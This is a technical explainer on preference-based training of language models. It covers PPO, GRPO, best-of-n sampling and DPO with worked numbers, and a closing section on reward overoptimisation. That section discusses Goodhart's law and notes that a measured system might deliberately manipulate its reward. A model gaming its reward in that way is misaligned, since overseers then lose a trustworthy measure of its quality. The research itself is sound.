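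The gradient estimate is noisy. If one reply scores 10 and another 11, this rule pushes up the probability of both, and the policy learns only from the small difference between the two pushes. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average of 10.5, pushes the better reply up and the worse one down. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled reply leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and the terms it subtracts therefore average to zero. Ideally, the subtraction gives the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action at the same point.

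### One update of PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates an advantage for every token and limits how far each batch of samples can move the policy. InstructGPT and most early RLHF projects used it.

The policy first generates replies to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability the policy assigned to each token it generated. InstructGPT's batches had 512 replies. Suppose one reply is a question about which part of town the user prefers, and the policy gave its first token, "Which", a probability of 0.30.

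The reward model then gives the finished reply a score, say 1.4. Its scores are unpredictable for replies cut off by the length limit, so Lambert recommends scoring only replies that end properly and penalizing the others.

Next comes the KL penalty. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio to the reference policy is a sum over tokens, and PPO can charge each token for its own share:

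$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If the reference policy gave "Which" a probability of 0.20, the penalty at $\beta = 0.02$ is $0.02 \times \log 1.5 \approx 0.008$. A token that has become less likely than under the reference policy receives a small bonus. The last token also receives the reward model's score of 1.4.

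To turn these rewards into advantages, PPO uses another network, which estimates the *value*: the total future reward expected from a given point onwards under the current policy. Suppose it predicts 1.0 before "Which" and 1.2 after it. Over this one step, the advantage is $-0.008 + 1.2 - 1.0 \approx 0.19$. One could also wait for the whole reply. If the rewards from "Which" to the end add up to 1.35, the advantage is $1.35 - 1.0 = 0.35$. The one-step estimate is only as good as the value network, while the longer one is noisier because it depends on every token that came afterwards. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual method, blends the two:

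$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

$V_t$ is the predicted value before token $t$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step estimate, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the full one. Reinforcement learning usually also discounts later rewards, but RLHF doesn't, because the score is for the whole reply. Like the reward model, the value network doesn't account for anything after the end of the reply.

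Finally, the software changes the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the positive advantage of "Which" pushes its probability up from 0.30, but the push stops above 0.36. If the advantage had been negative, the push down would have stopped below 0.24. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. If updates for other tokens had dragged "Which" down to 0.20 despite its positive advantage, the token would still receive its full push back up.

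At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. It matters from the second step on, when the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the replies. InstructGPT's training split each batch into eight parts and took one step on each. Meanwhile, the value network learns to predict the rewards that followed. The policy then generates a new batch.

Clipping limits movement away from the policy that wrote the current batch, which changes with each batch, while the KL penalty limits distance from the fixed reference policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while using no limit averaged $-0.39$, mainly because of a very low score on one task.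 Limiting each update with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74 at best. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

### Doing without the value network

PPO has to train a value network alongside the policy, and this network is often as large as the policy. Simpler methods instead compute their baseline from the rewards of other replies.

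REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several replies to the same prompt and subtracts from each reply's reward the average reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

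Suppose four replies to one prompt score 1, 2, 2 and 5. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5.

| Reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

Within a group, the two methods differ only by a constant factor, but the division in GRPO changes how much weight different prompts get. If the four replies had scored 2.1, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.5, their GRPO advantages would have been the same as in the table, although gaps that small could easily be errors of the reward model. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but Lambert notes that on a hard problem where only one attempt in the group succeeds, it gives that attempt less weight. If all the replies score the same, the model learns nothing from the prompt with either version.

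GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. Both GRPO and RLOO give every token in a reply the same advantage, so training makes a sensible opening less likely along with the bad ending that follows it. PPO can in principle give the two different advantages, if its value network predicts well. Lambert writes that research has not established the best way to train a value network from a language model, which is one reason developers like to avoid using one.

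Seemingly minor details also affect what the model learns. The standard form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each reply, so a token in a 100-token reply gets twice the weight of one in a 200-token reply with the same advantage. A long bad reply is therefore penalized less per token than a short one. Clipping each token separately can also stop the model from learning about rare but important tokens, such as a key step in an argument. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) therefore computes one probability ratio for the whole reply, averaged over its length, and clips that.

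GRPO needs a score for each reply, which can come from a preference model instead of a Bradley–Terry reward model. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares replies with a preference model, as Nash learning does, and scores each reply by its average result against the rest of its group. In its simplest setting, the method is identical to GRPO with that average as the reward.

### Choosing the best of several replies

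Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes $n$ replies to the user's prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

In the example with replies A and B, best-of-n gives B whenever at least one of the $n$ samples is B. The probability of this is $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 41% for five samples, 47% for six and 81% for sixteen. With six samples, best-of-n gives B slightly more often than the best trained policy at $\beta = 0.5$. Like $\beta$, $n$ controls the tradeoff between reward and distance from the reference policy, and increasing $n$ increases both.

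Best-of-16 needs no training and is easy to switch off or try with another reward model, but it generates sixteen times as much text for every answer. Training a policy takes compute up front, but the trained policy then writes only one reply per prompt. Best-of-n also can't find replies that the reference policy hardly ever writes, whereas training can raise their probability step by step.

Korbak and colleagues point out that discarding unwanted samples is another way to approximate the target policy. If the highest possible reward $r_{\max}$ is known, accepting each sampled reply with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$ and sampling again after a rejection matches $\pi^*$ exactly. In the example, this accepts B every time and A 13.5% of the time. The accepted replies are then 55% A and 45% B, as the formula requires, and each answer takes about 4.5 samples on average. That number rises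 quickly when $\beta$ is smaller or good replies are rarer.

### InstructGPT's results

InstructGPT, from 2022, is the best-known early test of the full procedure on general requests. Ouyang and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Each learned from 256,000 sampled replies, roughly eight per prompt. Each model's value network started as a copy of the reward model. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

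Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Some of that margin reflects how badly GPT-3 handled plain instructions, since InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples showing it what to do. InstructGPT also beat a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the comparisons and policy training added.

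Most of the judges were contractors who had also supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none gave similar verdicts. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should come only from the given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The training also made the model worse on some public benchmarks, which the researchers ran with a few worked examples in each prompt. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage. In HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of a description, and in the translation test, it translates French into English. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, and higher is better.

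| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an *alignment tax*. Their remedy was to keep training on ordinary text at the same time, by adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting documents from GPT-3's pretraining data:

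$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every sampled reply, which doubled the training time. The released InstructGPT models include this mix. The mix recovered most of the losses without much effect on labellers' preferences. The recovery was less complete when prompts contained no worked examples. In that setting, the SQuADv2 score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 with plain PPO, and the mix raised it only to 59.9. The DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.2 even with the mix, but the model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, so PPO didn't cause most of that loss.

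A stronger KL penalty could not replace the mix. When the researchers raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the default, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two policies only on replies to the training prompts, so it barely constrains what the model does with other kinds of text. Even with the mix, training the same model for twice as long lowered its scores on both benchmarks to slightly below GPT-3's.

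### What developers use now

GRPO and its variants are prominent in recent work, but the clearest examples from finished models don't involve preference rewards. Lambert lists DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as models trained with GRPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a variant of GRPO to train both versions of the language model Mellum 2, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. Its developers chose rewards computed by a program over RLHF because every training prompt had a clear test of correctness, and because noise from a learned reward model could drown out the useful part of the gradient. According to Lambert, many developers also drop the KL penalty when a program computes the rewards.

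For rewards learned from preferences, the recent evidence comes more from research experiments. *GOPO* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat prompts with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. It compared standard GRPO with a version that uses only the ranking of the rewards in each group. The ranking version reached GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts earlier, at step 175. An AI judge preferred its step-175 replies to those of the fully trained GRPO model 52% of the time, so the ranking version learned faster but its replies were about equally good.

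## Can the reward model be left out?

The formula for the best policy can also be used in reverse, to work out a reward for which a given policy is the best. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to train a policy directly on human choices, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is much simpler to run than PPO but does somewhat worse in most controlled comparisons. Many open models use DPO or a close variant.

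### Deriving DPO

The best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. In logarithms, that is

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Let $h^*(y)$ stand for the log-ratio $\log (\pi^* / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ of a reply, which measures how much more probable the reply is under the best policy than under the reference policy. Solving for the reward then gives

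$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute the second term, but it depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen reply $y_w$ and the rejected reply $y_l$:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\, h^*(y_w) + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, h^*(y_l) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. To get a loss, we replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and write $h_\theta$ for its log-ratio to the reference policy:

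$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with $\beta\, h_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward.

The cancellation requires both replies to answer the same prompt. If they answered different prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$ would remain. In a conversation, the prompt for each reply includes everything said before it, so two conversations that begin with the same request usually have different prompts by the second reply.

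We can check this on the earlier example, where the rewards were 0 for A and 1 for B, $\beta$ was 0.5, and the best policy moved the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.55 and of B from 0.1 to 0.45. The implicit rewards are $0.5 \log(0.55/0.9) \approx -0.25$ and $0.5 \log(0.45/0.1) \approx 0.75$. Both are 0.25 lower than the original rewards, which is the missing $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the gap between them is still 1. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward differs from some policy's implicit reward only by a constant for each prompt.

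PPO usually keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. DPO needs only the first two, and it doesn't require the policy to generate text during training. Developers can also compute the reference policy's probabilities in advance, which, according to Lambert, halves peak memory use.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policies give two replies the following log-probabilities. Each is a sum over the tokens in the reply, so the numbers are large and negative.

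| | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −42 | −36 |
| Policy P | −40 | −39 |
| Policy Q | −45 | −44 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Under P, the log-ratio is $+2$ for the chosen reply and $-3$ for the rejected one. Multiplying the gap of 5 by $\beta$ gives 0.5, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. Under Q, the log-ratios are $-3$ and $-8$. The gap and the loss are the same as under P, although the chosen reply is now about twenty times less probable than before training.

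Both policies still give the rejected reply 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one, because the reference policy made it so much more likely. DPO's loss measures only improvement over the reference policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the best policy for RLHF gives the replies that people preferred a higher probability than the ones they rejected. Otherwise, DPO's loss can fall while the policy still gives the rejected replies a higher probability.

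The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\hat{r}_l - \hat{r}_w)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat{r}_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected replies. Each step pushes the probability of the chosen reply up and that of the rejected reply down. The weight in front is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice, which is 38% for both P and Q. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

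The chosen reply can still lose probability because both pushes act on the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step changes the log-probability of the chosen reply in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The second term is the side effect of lowering the rejected reply's probability. If the replies are similar, their gradients point in similar directions, and the second term can exceed the first. Lambert writes that in practice the probabilities of both replies tend to fall, with the rejected reply's falling further.

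The lost probability has to go to other replies, and the DPO loss doesn't determine which ones. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three replies. The reference policy produces the first two 50% of the time each and never produces the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first reply beat the second. The loss is lowest whenever the second reply has zero probability, so a policy that produces the first reply 10% of the time and the third 90% fits as well as one that always produces the first. PPO could not learn to produce the third reply, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes and would be infinite for that reply.

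*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that probability can move from the preferred reply to replies with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less safe. Removing the pairs whose replies were most similar in the model's internal representations prevented this.

### IPO and KTO

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, and no value of $\beta$ limits that gap. A reward model trained on the same labels uses the same form of loss, but it may fit them less closely. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained both on randomly flipped labels. The DPO policy memorised them completely, while a reward model built on the same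 network stayed at chance.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to deal with this overfitting. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is the log-odds of winning, which rises by 2.3 when a reply's win rate goes from 99% to 99.9% and has no upper limit. IPO instead aims to raise the win rate itself, which can't exceed 100%. Its loss has a fixed target for the gap:

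$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The coefficient $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The following gaps in log-ratio minimise the two losses when many people judge the same pair and $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1.

| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

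IPO doesn't solve the other problems. Policies P and Q both have a gap of exactly 5, so both have zero IPO loss at $\tau = 0.1$, even though both favour the rejected reply and Q has made the chosen one much rarer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero loss always keeps this wrong ranking when the reference policy favours the rejected reply by more than the target gap. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that if the data leave out some replies, a policy with the lowest possible IPO loss can still have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

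DPO and IPO need pairs of replies, but chatbot users more often click thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses such labels. Let $z$ be an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy. In its basic form, the loss is $1 - \sigma(\beta(h_\theta - z))$ for a good reply and $1 - \sigma(\beta(z - h_\theta))$ for a bad one. The baseline $z$ takes the place of the second reply. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) describes KTO's effect as making good samples more likely and bad ones less likely.

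### DPO against PPO

Early results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J on the Reddit summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

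Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO had been set up badly. On programming problems, PPO with a small batch size cut the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference policy, the share rose to 44.4%. They then trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with PPO and with DPO. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's reply in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties. PPO's lead was far larger on the hardest programming problems, where DPO solved none. But the reward there came from running test cases, so this result is weak evidence about learning from preferences.

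*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the two methods on five preference datasets, using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same preference pairs for both. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training.

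The starting model can also matter more than the method. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports how often models trained on Anthropic's data beat the original instruction-tuned model, excluding ties. Some runs started from that model, and others started from a version first trained to imitate example replies.

| Model | Starting point | DPO | Training against a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
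| Qwen | Original | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen | After imitation | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma | Original | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma | After imitation | 54.2% | 75.9% |

DPO did best in one of the four cases, but imitation alone had already brought Qwen to 79.0%. The methods were not compared directly, so small differences between their results mean little.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out when RLHF or DPO should perform better with unlimited data. If the reward model can represent people's true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the policy network is adequate, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, in which they froze parts of either network to weaken it, agreed with both predictions.

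They expect reward models to have an advantage when data is limited, because scoring a finished reply is simpler than what a DPO policy has to learn. The policy has to get the probability of every token right, which depends on how the reference policy would probably continue from there. In a two-token task they constructed, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink to around $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is at least around $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is about $69/n$ against $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. Real rewards may not be this sparse, but a reward model also beat DPO at predicting preferences on small samples of real data.

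DPO's early success can't be due only to a weak reward model in the PPO runs, which is the explanation Shi and colleagues give. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Poor tuning of PPO probably contributed.

### Fresh samples from the current policy

PPO also differs from DPO in the text it learns from. PPO is online, meaning the policy keeps writing new replies during training. Standard DPO is offline and uses a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models. To isolate this difference, Tang, Guo and colleagues used the IPO loss for both online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). The offline runs took their pairs from the dataset. In the online runs, the policy wrote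 the pairs and a preference model trained on the same dataset picked the winners.

On all four datasets, the online policies reached higher peak performance and generally did better at the same KL divergence, as judged by a separate, stronger preference model. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so tuning doesn't explain the gap. Larger policies did not remove the gap, and neither broader data nor better replies in the dataset explained it convincingly. The offline policies were better at telling which of two replies was preferred, but they wrote worse replies. Offline training did improve when its data resembled the starting policy's own output.

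This is puzzling, since the preference model learned only from the same comparisons. Zhang and colleagues give a partial explanation. They had a simulated judge label Anthropic's data, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and with three rounds of *iterative DPO*, in which a reward model labels the policy's new replies. Iterative DPO won 72.7% of comparisons on average and ordinary DPO 63.3%. The reward model was better than the DPO policy at picking the best and worst of several new replies, though both had learned from the same pairs. Training DPO offline on both the original labels and the reward model's estimated probabilities raised the win rate to 68.0%, about halfway to that of iterative DPO.

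The value of fresh samples depends on how accurately they are labelled. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the original labels, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 11.3%, while ordinary DPO's was 37.6%. Iterative DPO took almost three times as long to train. It also brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to remove, because something has to judge the new replies.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, training on new samples closed most of the gap between DPO and PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. DPO on a safety dataset produced safe replies 55.4% of the time when the starting model had been trained only on unrelated instructions. Training that model on safe replies from the dataset before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%, and four further rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% or more and scored much higher on helpfulness.

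### What open models use

Developers of open models have mostly accepted the small loss in quality. In early 2026, Lambert recommended that most practitioners start with DPO or a similar method on preference data generated by AI models, because it is easy to run and lets them test changes to the data quickly. Tülu 3's developers partly followed the evidence on fresh samples in 2024 by including replies from the model they were training alongside replies from many others.

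Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, instead used preference data in which the chosen replies come from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The idea, known as delta learning, is that a clear difference in quality between the two replies matters more than which models wrote them. Such pairs should also be less likely to contain near-identical replies. Lambert nevertheless expects preference training to move back towards reinforcement learning, because developers already build and maintain reinforcement learning software to train reasoning models.

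## What happens when the reward is optimised too far?

Training against a reward model improves a policy's replies at first. If training continues too long, the reward model's score keeps rising while the replies get worse, which is called overoptimisation. The score (the proxy reward) only estimates a reply's true quality (the gold reward), so training favours overrated replies as well as good ones. Combining several reward models, selecting more cautiously and collecting fresh labels all reduce the damage, but none reliably prevents it.

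### How selection finds errors

Suppose a reward model's score is a reply's true quality plus random noise, and that both vary equally from reply to reply. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. The other point is luck, because replies with lucky scores are more likely to come out on top. If quality $X$ and noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, a reply with score $\hat{x}$ has an expected quality of

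$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that noise of this kind can't make replies worse. Expected quality still rises with the score, but by less than the score does.

Quality falls when the reward model's worst errors are among its highest scores. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a higher score than any good reply. Best-of-16 sampling picks a flawed reply 1.6% of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 more than 99%. A few extra samples help because they usually include a better ordinary reply, but with thousands of samples, the reply selected is usually a flawed one. Policy training can have the same effect by making flawed replies more common. A flaw this rare would barely change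 the reward model's average accuracy on a test.

Some reward model errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. It still ranks all replies correctly, so selecting harder on its scores can't lower their quality. With other errors, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then improve, as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard must reduce quality.

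The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification distinguishes four ways this can happen. Selection can favour noise, as in the first example, or unfamiliar cases where the measure no longer tracks quality. It can also favour a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. The system being measured can also deliberately manipulate the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

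### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard instead. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of replies, held back 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

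Two simple formulas fit the gold scores. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, and both coefficients differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means that overoptimisation sets in sooner. To find the peak, we set each derivative to zero:

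$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, where the gold reward is 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to about 1,400 samples. At twice that distance, the gain has disappeared. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance of its own peak.

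The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in gold reward. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved results, while going through the same comparisons four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

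PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for a similar change in reward, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. PPO also reached a higher peak gold reward.

The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. If this holds generally, developers have to choose a penalty that stops the policy near the peak in gold reward, which they can't locate from the proxy reward alone.

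The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. If the gold model is also wrong about what people want, training can exploit that error too, and the gold score won't show it. The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

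### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. There are many possible replies, and their gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each reply is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain over the starting policy satisfies

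$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The number of replies in the data limits how much the policy can improve. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so picking an unseen one gives an average result. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ replies. If reply quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected quality of that best reply is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log(2pM)}$ above average.

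The KL limit comes from an inequality in information theory. For every positive $t$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This expression is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data limit rises very slowly. These are its values when every reply is relevant ($p = 1$), and the KL budget above which the data limit becomes the limiting factor.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | KL budget |
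|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 14.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 6.18σ | 19.1 |

Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million raises the limit by only about 40%. Doubling the limit at ten thousand comparisons would take about 80 quadrillion. If only 1% of replies are relevant, the limit at ten thousand comparisons is lower, at 3.26σ, and the same increase in data raises it by 65%.

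Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and starting policy can come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit when both budgets are large. They recommend letting the KL budget grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because a larger budget risks overoptimisation with no prospect of a larger gain. The limit levels off but never falls, so it doesn't explain why quality declines after the peak, which depends on the errors of the particular reward model.

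To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n with many values of $n$, and recorded the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. Results were similar when they reweighted the samples according to the formula for the best KL-penalised policy. With noisy labels, the fit fell to about 95–96%.

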